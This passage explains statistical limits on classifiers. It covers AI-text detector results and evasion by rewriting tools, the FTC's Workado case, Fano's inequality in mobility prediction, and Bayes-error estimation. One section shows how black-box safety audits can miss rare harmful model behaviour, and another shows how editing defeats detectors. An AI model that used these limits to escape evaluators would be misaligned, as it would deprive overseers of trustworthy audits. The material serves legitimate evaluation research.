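Pangram's lowest AUROC implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.93. Its error rates imply a TV of at least about 0.97, because it caught 97% of AI passages and flagged no human ones. Zero false alarms in 1,992 human passages is compatible with a long-run rate of up to about 0.15%, or about 150 false alarms a year at a university that checks 100,000 human-written essays.

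The models in this test were far more capable than GPT-2, so the results are evidence against the assumption that TV becomes small as models improve. RoBERTa's failure shows only that this detector was out of date.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether the test was fair. Choosing passages from before 2020 ensures that people wrote them, but they came from public collections that the companies may have used to train their detectors. About half of the passages were excerpts from novels, and Jabarian and Imas mention in a note that some of the old novels have no full stops. A detector could have recognised those by their punctuation. But Pangram's AUROC never fell below 0.997 on news, blogs and reviews, so the novels can't explain the whole result.

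Detectors did worse on rewritten texts and very short ones. When Jabarian and Imas passed the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human, GPTZero missed around half or more of them in most categories. OriginalityAI missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught almost all of the longer ones. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero's AUROC fell as low as 0.78 and Pangram's as low as 0.96, although some of these groups contained only a handful of passages. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race between detectors, models and rewriting tools, and recommend regular audits.

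Developers continue to publish new detectors. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present one that lets the user choose the false positive rate, and report that it separated human from AI text better than earlier methods in their own tests. At the default rate of 5%, it would wrongly label the work of one in twenty human writers as AI-written.

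### Edited text

Jabarian and Imas tested only passages written entirely by a person or entirely by a program, but much real writing is a mixture. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of what they are trying to detect. Under one definition they quote, text counts as machine-generated if a machine produced, modified or extended it, so a student's own essay would count once a grammar checker had corrected it.

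Such a label describes how a text was produced, but the detector receives only the finished text. A student who corrects a missing comma ends up with the same essay with or without a program's help. The TV between unaided essays and essays with light machine corrections is probably small, so the bound may seriously limit detectors here even if they easily recognise essays written entirely by AI. Geng and Poibeau also expect people to pick up habits from the AI text they read, which would reduce the TV further.

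In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) work out how much editing makes detection impossible. (This is Saptarshi Chakraborty, not Souradip, who replied to Sadasivan and colleagues.) In their model, AI writes a text word by word, and at each position there is a fixed chance that the word comes from an editor instead. The editor may use any strategy, including one based on perfect knowledge of how people write.

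The result depends on the word that the AI overuses most compared with the human writer who most resembles it. Suppose the AI never uses any word, in any context, more than twice as often as that writer. If the editor supplies half of the words, they can reduce every overused word to the writer's frequency and fill the remainder with words the AI underuses. The edited text then has the same distribution as the writer's text, so a longer text doesn't help the detector. If the editor supplies less than half and the AI does use some word twice as often, the right test can be made as reliable as desired with enough text.

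This qualifies the argument from many samples, which holds only if some difference remains in the text. It also shows why false accusations are hard to avoid, because a test that never accuses a human writer cannot flag even the one who writes most like the model.

Real editors do not have perfect knowledge, and Li and colleagues also tested seven published detection methods on AI text in which they had replaced passages with human writing. Many of these methods average a score over all words, so a few very human-looking words can outweigh the evidence from the rest. When Li and colleagues limited how much any single word could count, one method, Binoculars, detected 27 percentage points more of the AI texts, with 20% of the text replaced at random and a false positive rate of 5%. The original method was therefore well below the limit.

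### The Workado case

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado claimed 98.3% accuracy for a detector built on a model that students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it online with their test results. The FTC alleges that Workado took the 98.3% from the students' tests on academic text and never tested the product on marketing copy, its main use. The students' best result on a mix of human and AI text from outside academia was 74.5%.

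When the FTC announced the case, it gave the product's accuracy as 53%, and one of its directors, Chris Mufarrige, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of non-academic AI texts that the model caught, which is a true positive rate. A coin that flags 53% of AI texts also flags 53% of human texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same evenly mixed test, the model flagged only about 4% of human texts, which is much better than chance. The comparison with a coin is fair for a user who submits only AI-written copy to see whether a detector would notice it, and the FTC makes that narrower point in the complaint.

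The FTC alleged that Workado lacked evidence for its claim, so it did not need a limit on TV to make its case. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) records that the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. Under the settlement, Workado must keep the evidence behind any claim about its detectors' performance. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

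The theorem would not have shown the claim to be false either. An accuracy of 98.3% on an even mix requires a TV of at least 0.966, and Pangram's results suggest that some kinds of text are that far apart. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that reliable detection from a single text is impossible when the distance is small, but they did not prove that it is small. The tests from 2025 indicate that it was large for unedited text from that year's leading models. The theorem is most useful against claims about short texts, light editing or models trained to imitate a particular writer, where the distance may be small. Even there, an evaluator has to find out how small it is before calling a score impossible.

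### Rare behaviour in an audit

The same bound limits safety tests of AI systems, where the distance can be easier to calculate. Suppose an auditor is testing a model for a harmful behaviour. One version of the model shows the behaviour once in every 10,000 conversations, and a second version never shows it but is otherwise identical. The auditor receives one of the two versions, with equal probability, and holds 1,000 test conversations with it.

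For a single conversation, TV is 0.0001. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that the distance over m independent tests is at most 1 − (1 − TV)^m, where TV is the single-test value. If both versions are run side by side in the same 1,000 conversations, their transcripts differ only if the behaviour appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. The auditor's accuracy is therefore at most (1 + 0.095)/2, or 54.8%, however the transcripts are analysed, because the two versions produce identical transcripts in more than 90% of these paired runs.

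The auditor would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of catching the harmful version. The number needed here grows as 1/TV rather than 1/TV², because a single occurrence is enough to identify the harmful version. If a million people each had one conversation a day with the model, the behaviour would appear about 100 times a day.

The gap is wider when conditions in use differ from those in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it always snows. Suppose a model causes harm only when some feature is present, and that feature occurs in one in 10,000 tests but in half of real conversations. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the rate of harm from 1,000 tests will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average, either for this model or for a harmless one.

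These limits apply to tests drawn at random from a distribution in which the behaviour is rare. An auditor who can guess what provokes the behaviour can test with prompts likely to bring it out. If those prompts produce it once in 100 conversations instead of once in 10,000, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

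## Mutual information and Fano's inequality

With two labels, the distance between their distributions determines the best possible accuracy. When a program has to name which of 1,000 people wrote a letter, the distance between any one pair of distributions is not enough to determine it. For such problems, Fano's inequality gives a limit on accuracy based on how many bits of information the input carries about the label. Its best-known application is a 2010 estimate that human movements are up to 93% predictable. Several programs have since scored above limits that researchers calculated in the same way.

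### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity. If the label Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits and 1,000 have 9.97 bits. Each bit corresponds to a yes/no question that halves the possibilities, so it takes about ten such questions to find one label among 1,000. Entropy is lower when some labels are more likely than others. If 10% of people have a condition, the entropy of whether a person has it is only 0.47 bits, because "no" is a good guess.

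Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the input X. In the yes/no test, half of the people have the condition and the test is right 80% of the time. Before the test the entropy is 1 bit. Either result leaves the labels at 80% and 20%, which is an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

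I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

When only 10% of people have the condition, the same test reduces the entropy from 0.47 bits to an average of 0.36, so it carries about 0.10 bits of information. The most accurate rule in that population is still to predict that no one has the condition, whatever the test result. An input can therefore carry information about the label without raising the limit on accuracy.

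Carrara and Ernst (2023), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search to Calculate Mutual Information in High Dimensions*, audit a classifier by comparing how many bits its input carries about the label with how many its output carries. By the data processing inequality, the output can't carry more than the input. The difference is the information the classifier loses, which is all of it if the classifier always answers "no".

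### Deriving Fano's inequality

Suppose a system sees an input X, which has one of M possible labels, and gives an answer A, which is wrong with probability e. Let E be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. An observer who knows only A is uncertain about both the label and E, and we can add up that uncertainty in two ways.

In the first, the observer learns the label. The label and the answer together determine whether the answer was wrong, so no uncertainty about E remains and the total is H(Y|A).

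In the second, the observer learns E first. This resolves at most h(e) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e:

h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))

If the answer was right, the observer now knows the label. If it was wrong, which happens with probability e, the label is one of the other M − 1, which leaves at most log₂(M − 1) bits of uncertainty. The total uncertainty is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) bits.

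Both calculations describe the same uncertainty, so H(Y|A) can't exceed that amount. The answer also leaves at least as much uncertainty as the input it came from, which gives the strong form of Fano's inequality:

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

The lowest error rate compatible with a given H(Y|X) is the one that makes the two sides equal. Finding it takes a numerical search, so textbooks often give a looser version that anyone can solve by hand. It replaces h(e) by 1 bit, the most it can be, and M − 1 by M. If the labels are equally likely, the result is:

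e ≥ 1 − (I(X; Y) + 1)/log₂ M

Scarlett and Cevher explain that log M is the initial uncertainty, and that the error can be small only if the mutual information is close to log M. The derivation assumes nothing about how the inputs or labels arise, or about the algorithm that produces the answer.

### One author among 1,000

Suppose a letter carries 3 bits of information about which of 1,000 equally likely people wrote it. The loose form limits accuracy to (3 + 1)/9.97, or 40%, and the strong form gives almost the same figure. For 90% accuracy, the letter would have to carry at least 8.5 bits by the strong form, or 8.0 by the loose one.

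More letters can help. Scarlett and Cevher show that if several samples are independent given the label, their joint information about the label is at most the sum of what each one carries. If each letter carries 3 bits, 90% accuracy therefore requires at least three letters. Three may still not be enough, because the letters can contain the same clues.

The 40% is an upper bound, and the best achievable accuracy may be far below it. Suppose the 3 bits consist of three yes/no facts that divide the authors into eight groups of 125. The best rule can only guess within the right group, so it is right 0.8% of the time. Suppose instead that 30% of letters contain a signature and the rest reveal nothing. The letters still carry about 3 bits on average, but the best accuracy is about 30%. To reach 40%, every letter would have to make one author 40% likely, with the remaining 60% spread evenly over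 the other 999.

Kom Samo (2021), in *LeanML*, proves that these conditions are sufficient in general. An input reaches the strong Fano limit if it leaves the same amount of uncertainty in every case and makes all labels other than the most likely one equally likely. Real handwriting or prose would rarely meet the second condition, because a person's style usually resembles some people's more than others'.

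### Two labels

For two equally likely labels, log₂ M is 1 and the loose form becomes e ≥ −I(X; Y), which is true of any error rate. The strong form still gives a limit. Its term with M − 1 is zero, which leaves H(Y|X) ≤ h(e). If the input carries 0.5 bits about the label, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, and the error must be at least 11%.

In the other direction, the Hellman–Raviv bound guarantees that the best rule has an error rate of at most H(Y|X)/2, or 25% in this case. If one of the two labels has probability p given a particular input, the best rule errs on that input with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Between p = 0 and p = 0.5, h(p) rises from 0 to 1 and never falls below the straight line 2p, so h(p)/2 is at least the error p. By symmetry, the same holds for p above 0.5. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound.

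An input that carries 0.5 bits about the class can have an error rate at either end of the range. For example, a symmetric test has an error rate of 11%. An input that identifies the class in half of the cases and gives no information in the rest has an error rate of 25%.

According to Kom Samo, the gap between the two bounds can be as wide as 16 percentage points with two labels. The yes/no test falls where the gap is widest. Its 0.28 bits are compatible with any Bayes error from 20% to 36%, and only the full table shows that the error is 20%. The input that settles half of the cases carries more information, 0.5 bits, but has a higher Bayes error, 25%. Carrara and Ernst suspected that such reversals would be uncommon but saw no way to prove it.

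"Pathological" seems too strong a word for the inputs that reach the Hellman–Raviv end, though Kom Samo, who worked for a company that sold software for estimating the best achievable performance, uses it. For example, a genetic test may find a known mutation in some patients and nothing informative in the rest, and a few AI-written essays contain a phrase that no student would write. With two labels, an evaluator who can estimate the Bayes error or the total variation distance directly will usually learn more from that than from the number of bits. Fano's inequality is more useful when there are many labels.

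### The 93% limit on predicting human movement

In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Song, Qu, Blumm and Barabási used three months of mobile-phone records to calculate a limit on predicting a person's next location. Each call placed the user near one phone tower, and they grouped the calls into one-hour intervals. The input was the person's history of towers, and the label was the tower for the next hour, which had many possible values.

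Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, describe the method step by step. Song and colleagues first had to estimate the entropy of the next location given the history. They couldn't calculate it directly, because almost every long history occurs only once, so they borrowed a technique from data compression, the Lempel–Ziv algorithm. At each hour i in a record of n hours, the method finds the shortest run of locations starting there that has not occurred earlier in the record. Let Λᵢ be its length. The estimate is:

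H ≈ log₂ n / (average of Λᵢ)

A person with a regular life repeats long sequences, so the shortest new runs are long and the entropy is low. For a record of 2,352 hours, or 14 weeks, log₂ n is 11.2. If the shortest new run is 15 hours long on average, the estimated entropy is 11.2/15, or 0.75 bits per hour.

Song and colleagues then put the estimate into the strong form of Fano's inequality, with M equal to the number of distinct locations in the person's record. With 0.75 bits and 50 locations, the highest possible accuracy is 93%. They found limits close to this figure for most users. Among people who typically ranged more than 10 kilometres, the limit barely depended on how far they travelled.

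The 93% is an upper limit, so there may be no program that can predict where people go 93% of the time. It also applies to a particular label, and much of the later argument is about how easy that label is to predict.

### Staying put

People are usually in the same place as they were an hour earlier. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured how much this contributes to the estimated limit on predictability, using the phone locations of 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. With one-hour intervals and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, roughly the scale of the 2010 study, they estimated an upper limit of 95.5% on prediction accuracy. A rule that always predicts no movement was right 88.3% of the time.

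They also argued that the limit must approach 100% as the interval shrinks or the squares grow, because a person will almost certainly still be in the same square a minute later. Their data followed this pattern.

To separate the two questions, Ikanovic and Mollgaard removed the time spent in each place and kept only the order of the places. The label became the next place the person would go. The estimated limit fell to 71.1%, while a simple rule that predicts the place that has most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time. Another group used the same data with a different definition of a place and estimated a limit of 68%.

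None of this makes the 93% wrong for the question Song and colleagues asked. A company that wants to know which tower will carry a phone's next call may care about exactly that question. But a developer who claims to predict where people will go next can't cite the 93% as the limit, because that claim involves a different label and a different set of cases.

### The number of candidates

The limit from Fano's inequality also depends, sometimes heavily, on the number of possible labels. If 3 bits of uncertainty about the label remain after someone has seen the input, the limit on accuracy is 35% with 10 labels, 63% with 50, and 78% with 1,000. The limit rises because the inequality allows for the case in which the probability of error is spread evenly over all the wrong labels, and with more labels, a smaller probability of error is enough to account for the 3 bits.

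Adding names that nobody would choose therefore raises the calculated limit without making prediction easier, so the limit remains valid but rules out less. According to a review by Xu and colleagues, Smith and colleagues shortened the list for human movement. A person can't cross a city in a few minutes, so for each place in a person's record, the researchers counted the different places that had directly followed it, and used the largest count. This lowered the estimated limit at every scale they tried, in some cases by more than 30%.

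Fano's inequality assumes that the true label is on the list of candidates, but a short list may omit it, as when a person goes somewhere new. The length of the list must also be chosen for programs that recommend the next film or product, where the list may be a whole catalogue. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the entropy-to-accuracy calculation to these programs and examines how the estimated limit changes with the number of candidates.

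### Scores above the limit

Some predictors have exceeded limits of this kind. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case, in which Lu and colleagues estimated an accuracy limit of 88% for 500,000 phone users and then reached 91% with a Markov chain, a model that predicts the next place from the current one alone. Part of the excess may be because the accuracy figure left out users on days when they had no recorded activity.

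Kulkarni and colleagues then tested seven kinds of model on three collections of location data, from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing. They removed every step in which a person stayed put, and the models had to predict the next place. The best were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The figures in the first four columns below come from the first version of the study, *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2018). The last column comes from putting the best score back into Fano's inequality.

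| Data set | Distinct places | Estimated entropy (bits) | Supposed limit | Best score | Highest entropy compatible with that score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivaMov (Lyon) | 2,651 | 6.63 | 50% | 76% | 3.5 |
| NMDC (Lake Geneva) | 2,087 | 5.08 | 65% | 78% | 3.2 |
| GeoLife (Beijing) | 3,892 | 7.77 | 43% | 70% | 4.5 |

If the scores are valid, the true entropies can't be above the values in the last column, and the estimates were far too high in all three cases. However, Kulkarni and colleagues calculated the limits for the whole data set and averaged the accuracy over individuals, so some of the gap may come from comparing different quantities.

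They gave two explanations for the excess, and the first is mistaken. The 2018 version states that Fano's inequality assumes a Markov process, in which the future depends only on the present or a few recent steps. As the derivation above shows, the inequality holds for any input and any label. Their second explanation is more convincing. The Lempel–Ziv method cuts a record into short runs, most only one or two places long, and misses connections between visits that lie far apart. Such connections exist, since Kulkarni and colleagues found that the mutual information between two visits falls slowly as the distance between them grows. A method that misses these connections overstates the uncertainty, while a recurrent network can use them.

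Han, Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, found the same problem in car journeys. They had more than 70 million trips, but each covered only about 35 road segments on average. They relabelled the roads and joined trips together to help the compression algorithm find patterns. Their estimated limit was still only about 82%, while an existing recurrent network predicted the next road segment with 87.8% accuracy. Han and colleagues explain that the entropy estimate is biased upward because no compression method can, on average, store data in fewer bits than the entropy, and Lempel–Ziv approaches the entropy slowly. With short records or many possible places, the estimate is usually still too high at the end of the data.

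### Errors in the other direction

Researchers have also produced limits that were too high. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *On Predictability of Time Series*, traced one cause to the 2010 paper, which did not specify the base of a logarithm. Many later researchers used the natural logarithm in the entropy estimate and base 2 in Fano's inequality, which cuts the entropy by 31% and raises the limit. In records of who met whom at a university in Bucharest, the average limit for 22 participants was 63% with mismatched logarithms and 39% with matching ones.

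Xu and colleagues tested the method with correct logarithms on artificial sequences whose true limit they knew. It did well on regular sequences but overstated the limit for highly random ones. For a sequence of ten places in random order, for example, no rule can be right more than 10% of the time in the long run, but the estimated limit was higher.

Small samples cause a different error in a simpler measure, the entropy of how often a person visits each place, ignoring the order of visits. In *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, de Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026) studied a month of location data from 543,155 smartphone users in ten countries. The median user made 77 visits to 19 places. A record this short misses many rarely visited places, so the person looks more regular than they are. In simulated records with a true entropy of 3.01 bits, the estimates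 came close to that value only after about 600 visits, and nine in ten real users had made fewer than that.

De Sojo and colleagues also found that, among people who visited the same number of places, those with fewer visits tended to have a higher compression-based entropy. This fits the slow convergence that Han and colleagues described, although people who move about more may also be more regular. These errors carry over into comparisons between groups. Women's entropy appeared about 5% higher than men's, but the difference shrank to about 1% when the researchers compared women and men with similar numbers of visits and places.

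### Limits from the Bayes error instead

The 2025 review treats the Fano method as the foundation of the field and still reports the 93% figure. It also notes that researchers can estimate the Bayes error directly, without estimating the entropy. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four location datasets, two of which contained Foursquare check-ins in New York and Tokyo.

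Nobody knows the true limit for such data, so the researchers replaced a share of the labels with random places, which caps the accuracy of any rule. With 90% of the labels random and 497 places, for example, no rule can be right more than about 10% of the time. The researchers raised the share from 0 to 90% and measured how far each estimated limit exceeded what was possible. The Lempel–Ziv method was too high by an average of 10 percentage points in New York and 11 in Tokyo, and the best Bayes-error estimator by about 5 and 3.

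A second test compared the estimates with the highest score among three prediction models. The Lempel–Ziv limit had a correlation of 0.96 with that score but differed from it by 44 percentage points on average. The closest Bayes-error estimator differed by about one point. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the best of three models may be well below the true limit, and an estimator that agrees with it would then be too low as well. Some agreement was also to be expected, because one of the three models supplied the main numerical description of each person's history that the estimators used.

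The New York and Lyon limits both came from a sound inequality and a compression-based estimate of entropy, but they were wrong in opposite directions. The New York limit was too high, so it could not have exposed a claimed accuracy somewhat above what was possible. The Lyon limit was too low, and an evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly rejected the recurrent networks' score as impossible. To reject a claim with Fano's inequality, an evaluator therefore needs an entropy figure that is certainly not too high. An estimate that starts high and falls slowly with more data, as Lempel–Ziv does on short records, is unsuitable.

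The last column of the table suggests a check that takes almost no work. The evaluator takes the best score that anyone has honestly reached on the same input and cases, and calculates the highest entropy that Fano's inequality allows for that score. If the estimated entropy is higher, the estimate is wrong, and so is any limit based on it.

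## Estimating the limit from data

The limits so far come from known or assumed distributions. An evaluator usually has only a sample of labelled cases from which to estimate the Bayes error (the lowest error any rule can reach). Estimates can be too high or too low, as the limits on human movement were. The dangerous mistake in a refutation is to overestimate the Bayes error, because that can make a genuine score look impossible.

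### What a trained classifier shows

The error rate of a trained classifier or a human expert is only an upper bound on the Bayes error. To refute a developer's claim of 5% error, an evaluator needs a lower bound showing that the Bayes error is above 5%, and training more classifiers can't provide one.

*Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) describes how neuroscientists train classifiers to identify a stimulus from a person's brain activity. Accuracy above chance shows that the activity carries information about the stimulus, and Fano's inequality converts the accuracy into a minimum number of bits. The true number may be much higher, so low accuracy doesn't show that a brain region lacks the information.

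The probabilities that a trained classifier reports can give an inaccurate estimate of the Bayes error. The estimate is the average, over all cases, of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the reported probability. Ishida and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a known Bayes error, and the estimate was too low in three of their four set-ups. They attribute this to the overconfidence of neural networks. An underconfident network would give an estimate that is too high.

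### Averaging soft labels

A soft label is the probability of each label for a case, instead of a single answer. If an evaluator has the exact probability cᵢ for each of n cases drawn from the population, the Bayes error formula becomes a simple average:

Estimate = (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

This estimate needs neither a classifier nor the inputs, so a hospital could supply its doctors' probabilities without releasing any patient records. Ishida and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average, and that with probability 1 − δ it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the Bayes error. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is about 0.7 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would support a Bayes error of at least 4.3%.

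In practice nobody has the exact probabilities, so the usual substitute is to ask several people to label each case and take the share who choose each label. With few labellers, this makes the estimate too low. A case with even odds should contribute 50% to the average, but three votes can't split evenly, so it contributes at most 33%, and nothing when all three people agree. The table gives the average result for two invented populations.

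| Labellers per case | Every case has odds of 80:20 (Bayes error 20%) | Every case has even odds (Bayes error 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 31.3% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is never upward. It can only make the estimated limit on accuracy too high, which is the safe direction for refuting a claim. The paper also shows that the bias is small when most cases are clear. With 50 labels per case and a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with the 56 allowed by the earlier proof.

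*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) corrects for the bias that comes from having few labellers. It uses GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, each labelled with emotions by a handful of people. After correction, the lowest possible error (the Bayes error) averages 3.7% over 28 yes/no questions, one for each label. The uncorrected soft-label averages are lower. The corrected error ranges from 0.3% for grief to 22% for "neutral". The low figure for grief doesn't necessarily mean it is easy to recognise, because a rare label always has a low Bayes error.

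### Impossible scores on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Ishida and colleagues estimated its Bayes error from CIFAR-10H, a data set in which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images. Their method handles only two labels at a time, so they divided the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, for example animals against man-made objects, or land against water and sky. They compared the estimates with the error rates of four neural networks. The best, a Vision Transformer, had an error rate below the estimated Bayes error in all four groupings.

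They first suspected that the Transformer had overfitted to the test set. About 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates or near-duplicates among the training images, so they repeated the test on ciFAIR-10, which replaces those images. The error rose slightly on ciFAIR-10 and much more on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that other researchers had built to resemble the original. This suggested some overfitting, but the Transformer's error stayed below the estimate even on the new images.

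The explanation was that CIFAR-10's labels came mostly from the search terms used to find the full-sized pictures. The dataset's makers had searched the web for terms such as "cat", shrunk the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and asked people to remove the wrong ones. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. Their votes measured how uncertain people are about a tiny picture, which is greater than the uncertainty a good classifier would have about the original label after seeing the same picture.

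To make the Transformer's error comparable with the estimated limit, Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels at random from the votes, 20 times, and scored the model against them. If 80% of people call an image an animal, even the best possible rule will disagree with labels drawn this way 20% of the time. The Transformer's error was level with the estimate or slightly above it, and they concluded that the model had reached, or nearly reached, the limit for CIFAR-10H.

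This second comparison can't reveal overfitting. The estimate is the average of the smaller vote share, and no classifier can have a lower average error against labels drawn from the votes. So the comparison shows that the Transformer is close to the best possible score on those labels, but an overfitted network's error would also have been no lower than the estimate.

They also collected several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Each label recorded whether the item belonged to a group of five categories, such as shirts and coats, or to the other five. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, with a 95% interval of ±0.08 points. This interval is much narrower than the general formula gives because people agreed about most images. A ResNet-18, an older and simpler network, had an error of 3.85% against labels drawn from the votes. Both errors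 refer to the same labels, so the gap of about 0.4 points is a fair estimate of how much a better network could improve.

### Calibrating the soft labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a way to use soft labels from the wrong process, such as the CIFAR-10H votes. It requires one label per case from the right process. An evaluator can use these to calibrate the soft labels, adjusting them until about 70% of the cases with a soft label of 70% actually have the label.

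Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. For example, if half of the cases are positive, half are negative, and the two groups never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. If every case gets a soft label of 50%, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the cases are positive, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%.

Even in less extreme cases, plugging in perfectly calibrated soft labels gives an estimate of the Bayes error that is either correct or too high. A calibrated soft label is a processed version of the information about a case, and by the data processing inequality, processing can't lower the Bayes error.

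Ushio and colleagues proved that isotonic calibration avoids the problem if the soft labels put the cases in the right order. The evaluator sorts the cases by soft label, then replaces the soft labels with the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the true labels. The bound on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about eight times as many cases. The ordering condition is demanding because whenever people found one image more cat-like than another, that image must really have been more likely to have the label "cat".

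On CIFAR-10, calibration brought the estimate down to a plausible level. On Fashion-MNIST, a cruder method that sorts soft labels into 25 bins gave an estimate well above the error of a trained ResNet, which can't be right. To compare methods without knowing the true Bayes error, Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee, a test that Renggli and colleagues published in 2021. FeeBee adds random errors to the labels, which raises the Bayes error by a calculable amount, and checks whether the estimate rises to match. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, both did well on most of their data sets.

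They also applied the method to 32,829 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with reviewers' average scores as soft labels and the final decisions as true labels. The result is better read as the lowest possible error when predicting the committee's decision from the average score, though they describe it as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. Someone who read the paper, or the committee's discussion, would have a different input and a different limit.

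Many claims use AUROC instead of accuracy, and soft labels can give a limit for that too. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that if c and c′ are the soft labels of two randomly chosen cases and θ is the base rate, then:

Best AUROC = 1 − E[min(c(1 − c′), c′(1 − c))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

For the yes/no test with equal groups, the soft labels are 0.8 and 0.2, the expected minimum is 0.10, and the best AUROC is 0.80, as before. The estimate is much less certain when one label is rare. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the guarantee is about ±0.04 when the groups are equal and ±0.19 when the base rate is 1%.

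### The nearest-neighbour error

A second method needs only ordinary labelled data. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new case the label of the most similar case in the data. In 1967, Cover and Hart worked out how its error relates to the Bayes error when the data are unlimited.

With enough data, the nearest neighbour is almost identical to the new case, so both have the same probability p of the label. The rule is wrong when their labels differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Let q be the smaller of p and 1 − p. The average of q is the Bayes error β, and the average of 2q(1 − q) is the nearest-neighbour error e. Because 2q(1 − q) is a concave function, its average can't exceed its value at the average of q, so e ≤ 2β(1 − β). Solving for β gives:

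β ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2e))/2

If the one-nearest-neighbor rule has an error of 20% on a two-class problem with unlimited data, the Bayes error is between 11.3% and 20%. It can't be above 20% because the best possible rule is never worse than the nearest-neighbor rule. The Bayes error is 11.3% if every case is equally uncertain, and 20% if 60% of cases are certain and the rest have even odds.

Taking the majority label among more neighbours narrows the range of possible Bayes errors. Devroye (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, proved a bound that holds for every distribution. With 25 neighbours, the limiting error is at most 1.094 times the Bayes error, so a limiting error of 20% would imply a Bayes error of at least 18.3%.

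All these results depend on unlimited data. With a finite sample, a case's nearest neighbours may not be similar to it. Suppose the Bayes error is zero, but each case has hundreds of irrelevant measurements that outweigh the relevant ones, so the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 45% of the time. The formula would give a "lower bound" of 34%, and an evaluator who trusted it would reject a perfect classifier. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the bound to allow for finite samples. Wheat and colleagues note that the formula holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity, so they treat its result as just another estimate.

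### Estimates from the overlap of two distributions

A third route estimates how far apart the two groups' distributions are, then converts the distance into a bound. One measure of their overlap is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, B = Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when they never overlap. Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamics of classifiers*, gives the corresponding lower bound, where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of the two groups:

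β ≥ 1/2 − (1/2)√(1 − 4π₀π₁B²)

For the yes/no test, B is 0.8 and the bound is exactly 20%. For two equal groups with normal measurements at a separation of 2, the bound is 10.2% and the true Bayes error is 15.9%.

The bound is valid if B is known, but B is hard to estimate from complicated inputs. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) describes an alternative, the Henze–Penrose divergence, which an evaluator can estimate directly from labelled data. The evaluator links all the cases into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links between cases with different labels. If these make up a fifth of all links and the data are unlimited, the Bayes error lies between 11.3% and 20%, the same range as for a nearest-neighbour error of 20%.

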